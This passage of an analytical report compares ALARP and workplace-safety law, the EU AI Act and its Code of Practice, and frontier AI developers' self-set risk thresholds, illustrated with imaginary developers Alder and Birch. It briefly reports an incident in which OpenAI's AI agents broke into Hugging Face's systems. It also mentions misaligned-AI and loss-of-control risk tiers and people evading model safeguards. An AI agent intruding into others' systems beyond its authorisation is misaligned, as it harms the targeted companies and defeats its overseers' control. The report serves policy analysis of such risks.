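Supporters of a weaker ALARP test like to quote the phrase "unjustified gloss" from this part of his judgment. He used it to criticise Smith's view that a cost must be at least substantially disproportionate before it can excuse an employer, but he acknowledged that the court did not need to decide the point. Edwards therefore remains the usual authority, and ONR still tells its inspectors to apply gross disproportion.

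Accepted practice is a limited defence. Lord Mance called it "no more than a factor", and Lord Dyson added that a code may not protect an employer if interested parties have lobbied to weaken it or if it has fallen behind the science. Employers who know more than average may also have to do more. Pretty Polly and Courtaulds, a large textile group, understood by early 1983 that noise below 90 decibels harmed some workers. Courtaulds had opposed a stricter European limit because of the cost. The court held that both companies should have acted by the start of 1985, five years before other employers.

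The trial judge admitted that it was unattractive to treat companies with safety departments worse than those that "wallow in relative ignorance". An AI developer that tests its models thoroughly could likewise acquire duties sooner than a rival that does not. The law requires every employer to keep reasonably up to date, which reduces the incentive to remain ignorant but does not remove it.

According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the two dissenting judges thought that employers should have known of the danger by the late 1970s and could have provided ear protection at "not inordinate cost". They seem right about cost, because ear protectors are cheap. The majority's better argument was about fairness to employers who had followed clear official advice.

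### The T.J. Hooper and the American general duty clause

American courts also refuse to let an industry set its own standard of care. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather reports that led others to take shelter. The owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand answered that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap new device, and that courts must finally decide what care requires.

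The general duty clause of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It applies where no specific safety standard covers the hazard. Since a 1973 judgment, the government has had to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible measure would have eliminated or materially reduced it. The burden of proof is therefore the reverse of the one in section 40. The clause protects only the employer's own workers, so it has no equivalent of section 3.

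A company's own safety rules can be evidence against it under this clause. The safety agency cited SeaWorld after a killer whale called Tilikum killed a trainer in Florida in 2010. SeaWorld argued that its training and procedures made the work safe, but a federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, partly because SeaWorld had written special precautions for Tilikum, which indicated that it knew he was dangerous. A written risk assessment at an AI company might have the same effect. If Alder, the imaginary developer with the 3% limit, records a 2% yearly chance of a hospital attack, it can hardly claim later that nobody foresaw one.

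### What a certificate can still do in court

British regulators treat a certificate as one piece of evidence among many. HSE's *ISO 45001 health and safety management standard* says that adopting the standard may help companies demonstrate compliance with the law, and that in some respects it goes further than the law requires. But inspectors will continue to rely on "a wide range of evidence and observations", and a company that hires consultants or certifiers remains legally responsible for its risks. WorkSafe New Zealand's *New occupational health and safety management system standard* states more bluntly that adopting ISO 45001 does not necessarily mean that a business complies with the law.

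ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight that a court would probably give them. Approved codes of practice, which have a special status under the 1974 Act, rank highest, followed by regulators' guidance. International standards are in a lower group, along with advice from industry bodies. EU law gives certain official standards more weight by presuming that products built to them are lawful, but sections 2 and 3 of the Act contain no such presumption for ISO 45001.

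Even a standard high in this ranking helps only if it covers the disputed measure. An ISO 45001 certificate shows that the factory had a method for assessing the forklift aisle. To show that leaving out the barrier was reasonable, the managers would need evidence about the barrier itself, such as its cost or any new danger it would create.

An Australian prosecution shows that a plant can be unsafe even when its safety management system is well regarded. In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, killed two workers and injured eight. About six months earlier, a team from Esso's parent company, Exxon, had assessed the plant's safety management system and concluded that staff used it extensively and understood it well. A Royal Commission found that Esso had not taught its operators how dangerous it was to let hot oil into a vessel that had become extremely cold.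 Esso had also planned a systematic hazard study of that part of the plant but never carried it out. A jury convicted the company of safety offences, and in 2001 the judge fined it A$2 million. The assessors came from Esso's owner, not a certification body, but an outside certifier who sampled the same documents could well have reached the same conclusion.

A certificate may matter more after conviction. Under the Sentencing Council's 2016 guideline for England and Wales, the fine depends heavily on culpability. In the most serious category of harm, the starting point for a company with a turnover of at least £50 million was £2.4 million if it had fallen far short of the proper standard and £300,000 if it had not. Significant efforts to address the risk, even inadequate ones, support the lower figure, and audit records can help to prove those efforts.

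The same records can increase the fine. If an auditor had warned the factory about its forklift aisle two years before the accident, the prosecution could use the report to show that managers ignored the danger. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, quotes a warning from HSE that too much attention to a system's documents can distract a company from controlling the risks.

### The same decision before an auditor and a court

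Alder's auditor asks whether Alder met its own limit of 3%, and at 2% it did. A court applying section 3 would ask whether Alder could reasonably have done more. Its rival Birch cut the same 2% to 0.4% with a filter and identity checks, so Alder could hardly argue that these measures were impossible.

Suppose they would cost Alder £400,000 a year, and an attack on a hospital would kill 10 patients on average. The number of deaths Alder could expect to avert each year is

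10 × (2% − 0.4%) = 0.16.

At £2 million for each death prevented, the safeguards are worth £320,000 a year. They cost 1.25 times their benefit, which is below even the factor of two that HSE's nuclear inspectors started from for low risks to the public. Under Edwards, Alder would probably break the law by leaving them out, though it would keep its certificate.

Hand's approach could lead to a different answer. In a 1947 case about another barge, he suggested that a defendant is negligent if a precaution costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. This formula gives no extra weight to safety. On these figures the safeguards cost more than the loss they avert, so Alder would not be negligent. If each attack also cost the hospital £10 million in repairs and cancelled treatment, the benefit would rise from £320,000 to £480,000, and Alder would be negligent.

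Alder could not defend itself as the knitting companies did in Baker, because they had followed a figure that a government department published after expert study. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure, so Alder's 3% is only its own opinion. If most developers adopted similar limits, a British court would give their practice some weight, but it could still find that the whole industry had been too lax.

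### Whether a general duty covers AI developers

Section 3 of the 1974 Act is the closest thing Britain has to a general safety duty on AI developers. It binds "every employer", and a model that helped someone attack a hospital would create a risk to health. If section 3 covers releasing a model, developers in Britain must already reduce the risk of catastrophe as far as is reasonably practicable, and they would have to prove that they had.

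British courts do not appear to have tested that reading. A developer would probably argue that the criminal exposed the patients to danger and that the developer only supplied a general-purpose tool. Prosecutors could reply that the developer knew how criminals used such tools and could have made misuse harder. ONR expects nuclear operators to assess risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within their control or influence. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, it loses most of that control, and the decision to publish becomes the main thing for a court to examine.

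The Act also applies mainly to work in Great Britain, and many of the largest developers train their models elsewhere. An American company's British office might have no control over a model's release. Section 6 puts duties on those who design and supply articles for use at work, but it was written with machinery and equipment in mind, and it is unclear whether a model reached over the internet would count as such an article.

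Even where section 3 applies, no one checks a developer's case before release. A nuclear operator needs a licence and an offshore operator needs HSE to accept its safety case, but an AI developer can release a model without HSE's approval. Inspectors also have little established good practice to compare the developer's case with, so a court would have to weigh rival estimates of a risk that nobody can measure well.

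American law protects the public less, because the general duty clause would cover an AI company's staff but not the hospital's patients. The patients would have to sue for negligence under state law. A court could then follow *The T.J. Hooper* and find the industry's precautions inadequate, but normally only after someone had been hurt and could trace the injury to the developer. A reckless release that harmed nobody would not create liability, whereas under section 3 exposing people to the risk is enough. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

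Both systems rely on the threat of a penalty after the event. That threat is weak for a catastrophe because a developer, like the small Norwegian operator with 2 billion kroner, cannot lose more than it owns.

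## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

British and American safety duties would mostly apply to an AI developer after something had gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also sets duties that a company must meet before it releases a product. It bans a short list of practices as unacceptable, the only case in which the legislators themselves decided that a risk was too high.

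For other serious harms, the Act has two separate regimes. High-risk AI systems are those whose use could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency calls. General-purpose models with systemic risk are the most capable models of the kind used in chat assistants, and their misuse or failure could do harm on a large scale. Neither regime sets a maximum level of risk. In both, the provider (the company that puts the product on the market under its own name) is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

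### High-risk systems: "judged to be acceptable"

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current wording, which requires that the risk remaining after those measures, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment, so it falls to the provider, which has to run the process.

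Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer with the 3% limit, also sells software that ranks emergency calls for ambulance services. Article 9 requires Alder to test the software against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the software's purpose. Alder decides that the software may rank no more than 5 in every 1,000 life-threatening calls too low. In tests, it ranks 4 in every 1,000 too low. At that rate, in a region with 10,000 life-threatening calls a year, the software would rank 40 of them too low, while Alder's threshold would allow 50.

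Even if Alder passes the test, Article 9 requires it to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Alder should add a second model to recheck low-ranked calls if that would halve the errors. Read literally, the clause is stricter than ALARP because it does not mention cost.

Other parts of Article 9 soften it. The article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and it calls for an appropriate balance in implementing the measures. It is unclear how far these phrases allow arguments about money. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk through proportionality and ALARP, which would let Alder use cost as a justification in an extreme case.

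Alder can change its threshold without anyone's consent, but it has to define the threshold before testing. It could not score 6 and then claim that 6 had been the limit, but it could set a limit of 6 for the next round of tests. An inspector who objected would have to argue that the new figure did not suit the purpose.

### Who checks a high-risk system

Article 17 requires a documented quality management system that "ensures compliance with this Regulation" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 17 Quality Management System*). The system must include the risk management process from Article 9 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 17*). Alder's decision about the 5 in 1,000 therefore becomes part of a management system, as it would under ISO/IEC 42001, but the purpose of this system is to comply with a law.

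For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider assesses its own conformity. Notified bodies, the kind of organisation that approved PIP's quality system, assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, then monitors the quality system. An assessor who reads the documentation for a specific product is better placed than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor to ask why its remaining risk is acceptable, but would still have no official figure to compare that risk with.

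National market surveillance authorities have the strongest power to reject the provider's judgement. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system, and they can act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. A large company that breaches its duties as a provider faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority that thought 5 in 1,000 too lax could force Alder to do better, but no authority has to approve the threshold before the ambulance service starts using the software.

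### What a harmonised standard does for the provider

Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards bodies, which write harmonised standards to support particular laws. Once the Official Journal of the EU cites a harmonised standard, products that comply with it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission says this presumption shifts the regulatory burden of proof onto public authorities.

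This is the opposite of section 40 of Britain's 1974 Act, under which an employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, even if it holds certificates. If Alder followed a harmonised standard on risk management, an authority would have to overcome the presumption before it could find the 5 in 1,000 unacceptable. If the standard only required Alder to choose a threshold and record its reasons, the presumption might protect a lax threshold. The legal weight of the provider's judgement therefore depends on how demanding the standard is.

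The standards are unlikely to contain the missing numbers. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, asks for clear requirements on processes and outcomes and for criteria that providers must observe when they test their safety measures. But it accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. The draft European standard on risk management likewise requires objective acceptability criteria without specifying a level.

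### Why Europe did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, shortly after negotiators reached political agreement on the Act. In January 2024, DLA Piper's *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* reported that ISO/IEC 42001 was expected to be adopted by the European standards bodies and to become a harmonised standard. Certified companies could then have used it as evidence of compliance.

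The Joint Research Centre's scientists thought ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, calling it "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act". They objected that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. They also objected that these standards focus on organisations, while the Act regulates products. These were the scientists' own views, but the European Commission also finds that the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of Article 17 of the Act.

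The first objection is a little overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to assess consequences for individuals and societies. But the company then compares those consequences with criteria based on its own objectives. The second objection is easier to confirm. In slides comparing the requirements of Article 17 with existing standards, BSI (2026) finds nothing in ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 that matches Article 17's first requirement, a strategy for complying with the regulation.

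Kovrr, a company that sells risk software, writes that the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC considered ISO/IEC 42001 but declined to use it. The committee wrote its own standard, EN 18286. It released a draft for comment on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. Annexes to the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, match its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to either standard can reuse much of its work.

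Because the committee was late, CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and that the committee would then deal with comments in the next edition. An organisation that found a weak clause in the draft might therefore have to wait for the second edition to get it changed, while providers relied on the first. CEN and CENELEC called the arrangement exceptional and temporary. The drafters did hear from some outsiders early on, including the consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed from the beginning according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

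EN 18286 came out in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The standard does not settle what level of risk is acceptable. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) describes it as covering only quality management and complementing other standards on subjects such as risk management. Its legal effect may also be narrow, because the European Commission's request to the standards bodies ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, and quality management is in Article 17. Following EN 18286 should help a provider show that it is well organised, but the provider could not use the standard to show that its remaining risk is acceptable.

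### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act. EN 18286 appeared only days before that date, and the standard on risk management was still unfinished. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

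The delay gives the committee time to finish, but until it ends, no authority can enforce Article 9 against a threshold like Alder's. For at least another year, the meaning of "acceptable" will be left to drafting committees and academics.

### The Code of Practice: providers write the criteria and justify them

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk. The Act presumes that a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold unless the Commission updated it.

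Those detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard, because adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

A signatory first writes a framework that sets out how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, at least one of which must lie beyond what the current model has reached. Tiers are required for the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the signatory may use another kind of criterion if tiers do not suit. It must justify why its tiers and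 criteria ensure that each risk, and the total risk, is acceptable.

The provider also has to leave a safety margin, which should allow for abilities that emerge after testing, abilities that the tests miss, and safeguards that people evade.

Suppose Alder trains a model of its own that is large enough to fall under these rules. It tests the model on simulated break-ins to hospital networks and decides that a success rate of 50% would be unacceptable without extra safeguards. When Alder released its last model, outside experts found better ways of prompting it and achieved a success rate 15 percentage points higher than Alder's own testers had. Alder therefore subtracts 15 points as a safety margin and acts at 35%. The new model scores 38%, so Alder must add safeguards and assess the risk again, although it could have released the model unchanged without the margin.

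Under the Code, a company may go ahead with developing, using or selling a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, then repeat the assessment. For companies that follow it, the Code therefore closes two gaps in ISO/IEC 42001, which apparently lets a manager accept a risk above the company's own limit and lets the company leave internal research models out of scope.

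Alder still chooses the level. Birch might set its tier at 30% and Alder at 50%, and both could offer a justification. The Code also accepts risk estimates given as ratings such as "moderate" or "critical", so a provider could conclude that a "moderate" risk of a catastrophe is acceptable without saying how likely the catastrophe is.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that tiers still limit companies, because they must decide which capabilities would be unacceptable well before a release. This is a real gain, but the provider can rewrite the tiers. The Code requires it to review its framework at least every 12 months and to log how and why the framework changed. If Alder raised its tier from 50% to 60% a month before a release, it would have to log the change and its reason, but it would not need permission.

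### What the AI Office can do about lax criteria

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sees far more than the clients or neighbours of an ISO-audited company do. Signatories to the code must confirm their framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Before release they must also write a model report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable, and how the company reached its decision. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results themselves.

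Alder could send its documents to the AI Office and release the model without waiting for a reply, whereas a British offshore operator cannot start production until HSE has accepted its safety case.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to comply with its obligations. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to mitigate the risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

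If officials thought Alder's 50% was too high, they would probably raise it with Alder first. The Act provides for a structured dialogue before the Commission requires any measures, and if Alder offered to lower its tier during those talks, the Commission could make the promise legally binding. If Alder refused, the Commission would have to rely on the Act, because the Code is voluntary. It could argue that Alder had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, using the Code's requirement for "appropriate" tiers as evidence of what a careful provider would do. Alder could reply that the EU has published no figure, and a court would have to decide. A British nuclear inspector has a stronger case because she can cite a basic safety level published in advance.

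The Commission does not appear to have publicly rejected any provider's criteria so far. Its powers are only a few months old. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office's staffing may matter as much as its powers. In their 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter recommended expanding the Office's safety unit to 100 people and raising pay to attract technical experts. They also warned that no one at the Office was responsible for following frontier AI development. To challenge Alder's 50%, an official would need to know how a score on simulated break-ins relates to attacks on real hospitals, a question Alder's staff have had years to study.

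### The dispute over who should judge acceptability

Legal scholars criticised the treatment of acceptable risk before the Act was finished. Fraser and Bello y Villarino's *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called "unworkable" the Commission's original approach, which required any residual risk to be judged acceptable. The paper supported amendments by the European Parliament that would have brought in reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits, along with more involvement of affected people and more guidance from regulators.

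The final text only partly satisfied them. It refers to the "relevant" residual risk instead of "any", and it limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate. But the word "reasonably" does not appear in the acceptability test, and the article does not require a provider to ask the people at risk what they would accept. In the ambulance example, the provider could decide whether 5 in 1,000 is too many without consulting callers or paramedics.

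Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford were more concerned about standards bodies. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), they argued that harmonised standards for AI would have to deal with hard moral questions, such as what counts as fair. If the standards bodies answered them, the answers would lack democratic legitimacy, because technical committees tend to exclude the public. Standards that covered only what everyone already agreed on would leave the hard questions to developers and create a false sense of safety.

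The draft standard on risk management lets providers set the acceptable level of risk, which is close to the second outcome. Laux and his colleagues proposed that standards should instead require minimum testing and public reporting, so that people affected locally could make the ethical choices. An ambulance service that knew the error rates of Alder's software and a rival's could choose between them. Disclosure would help much less with Alder's chat assistant, because a hospital that read about the risk and bought a different product could still be attacked.

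The two proposals fit different problems. Guidance on reasonableness would help an authority judge thousands of dissimilar high-risk systems, for which a single number would make little sense. The case for a common limit is stronger for general-purpose models, because they have few providers and their worst risks fall on the public. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work towards shared risk tiers for advanced AI. They favoured quantitative tiers linking dangerous capabilities to expected harm, with systematic qualitative modelling where adequate quantification isn't possible. Shared tiers would prevent Alder from choosing 50% while Birch chose 30%.

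Shared tiers would still have to measure risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that capability thresholds stand in for risk without stating how likely or severe the harm would be. American aviation rules, by comparison, limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. A model's success rate at simulated break-ins does not measure how many criminals will try to use it or how well hospitals defend themselves, so the same 38% success rate could mean a small risk one year and a large one the next. Ziosi and colleagues also consider capability thresholds poorly suited to harms that model tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

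The European Commission could set some of the risk criteria itself instead of leaving them all to providers and standards bodies. Article 41 of the AI Act allows it, under certain conditions, to adopt common specifications for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and these could in principle include an upper limit on risk. Officials who answer to elected governments and the European Parliament would then choose the limit, which would meet some of the objections about legitimacy. But they would also have to defend a figure for a kind of catastrophe whose risk nobody can yet estimate well.

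## Frontier AI developers' own thresholds and the American laws that check them

AI developers were writing their own limits on catastrophic risk before the EU asked them to in its code of practice. In the United States, where the largest developers are based, new state laws require developers to publish such limits but let them choose the level.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks defining the thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below these thresholds.

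*Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, shows that each company sets its own thresholds for the risks it considers intolerable. Companies would take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", but no government had to agree to the result. Unlike Norwegian oil operators, who answer to a regulator if they exceed their own criteria, the Seoul signatories had made only a public promise.

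In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. A regulator could have checked a developer's limit against such a threshold, as ONR's inspectors do with the basic safety level. None of the American state laws passed since then includes such a threshold.

### Capability thresholds in three frameworks

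Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on capability thresholds, like the tiers in the EU's code, rather than a maximum yearly chance of disaster.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development. The second version, from April 2025, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability below which such a risk is small enough. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide.

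Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra mitigations. The latest version, from April 2026, added a lower set called tracked capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which the company makes itself. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new version an improvement but described its governance section as thin and its outside accountability as limited. Google DeepMind announced the version in a note added to a blog post from the previous September, without a press release.

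Anthropic explains in more detail who makes the decisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help oversee the company. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Like an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, the reviewer can find that Anthropic skipped a step but is not asked to judge whether a threshold is too high.

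Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes made a requirement easier to meet just before it applied. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stricter security standard, ASL-3, had to withstand. Eight days later it activated the standard for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to that danger. That may well be right, but no outsider had to accept the argument before the change took effect.

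Breaches of the policy have had mild consequences. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) records that it disclosed the delay, judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep risk "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under this pledge, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The pledge contained no number, but it worked like a risk acceptance criterion because Anthropic had to reduce the risk or stop.

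By early 2026 Anthropic was finding its thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy containing the thresholds.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding. For example, before building a system that could automate the work of top research teams, a developer should make a strong argument that the system would not make even users backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

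Anthropic reasoned that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause would backfire depends on how competitors respond. Suppose Birch, the stricter of the two imaginary developers, adds 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and Alder adds 3. If Birch pauses and Alder changes nothing, the total falls from 4 points to 3. But suppose Birch's customers move to Alder, which then grows faster and takes more risks. The pause increases the total risk only if Alder's contribution rises above 4 points, an increase of more than a third. That could happen, particularly if Birch's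 safety research had been helping everyone, but it isn't obvious that it would. The policy gives no such estimate, so readers cannot tell when Anthropic would consider a pause worthwhile.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will match their overall level of protection. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

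A related clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's rewritten policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge not to develop a model whose risks the developer cannot keep below its thresholds. Under the policy, Anthropic explains in regular Risk Reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and it can consider the risks that other companies' models already pose. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve it. Their approval is a real check, but a comparison with rivals cannot set an upper limit on risk, because the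 risk that Anthropic could justify by comparison would rise if every developer's models became more dangerous.

### Anthropic declares a threshold met

Whether the threshold for automated research has been met depends heavily on who makes the judgement. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as twice the earlier rate of progress. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective computing by 9. At double the rate, one year brings two normal years' progress, which multiplies effective computing by 9 × 9 = 81.

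In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the definition of the threshold by requiring that progress also be twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose progress on some index of capability would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5 without AI tools, and the tools kept it at 10. Anthropic's researchers would be advancing twice as fast as they could without AI, but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than its earlier rate. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress might continue, and that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway improvement.

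METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, then studied Anthropic's progress with access to internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate as about double the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold lies inside that range, so the data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

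Five days later, in a prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before the prospectus says that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

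Some of Anthropic's obligations depend on whether a particular model has crossed this threshold. Its policy calls such a model "highly capable" and requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers one. Its promise to delay when it is in the lead also depends on having, or being about to have, such a model. A declaration about the company's overall progress leaves it unclear whether any current model qualifies, and Anthropic itself interprets the policy.

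### OpenAI declares Astra Critical

OpenAI faced a similar decision. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra. Under its framework, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework's 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

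Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training it does to prepare models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pauses to the early evidence about Astra and to a separate incident in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

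On 1 September OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach it. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the model's full capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

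The episode is evidence that a limit a company sets for itself can have some effect. OpenAI reported an unwelcome finding about a flagship product and gave up weeks of training in a highly competitive industry. But OpenAI also decided when its safeguards were good enough, and it released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning. During those weeks it was also rewriting the framework it was applying. That framework gave no outsider a power over Astra like HSE's power to refuse an offshore operator's safety case.

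### California's SB 53 and the meaning of catastrophic risk

State laws now give the companies' frameworks some legal force. The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care.

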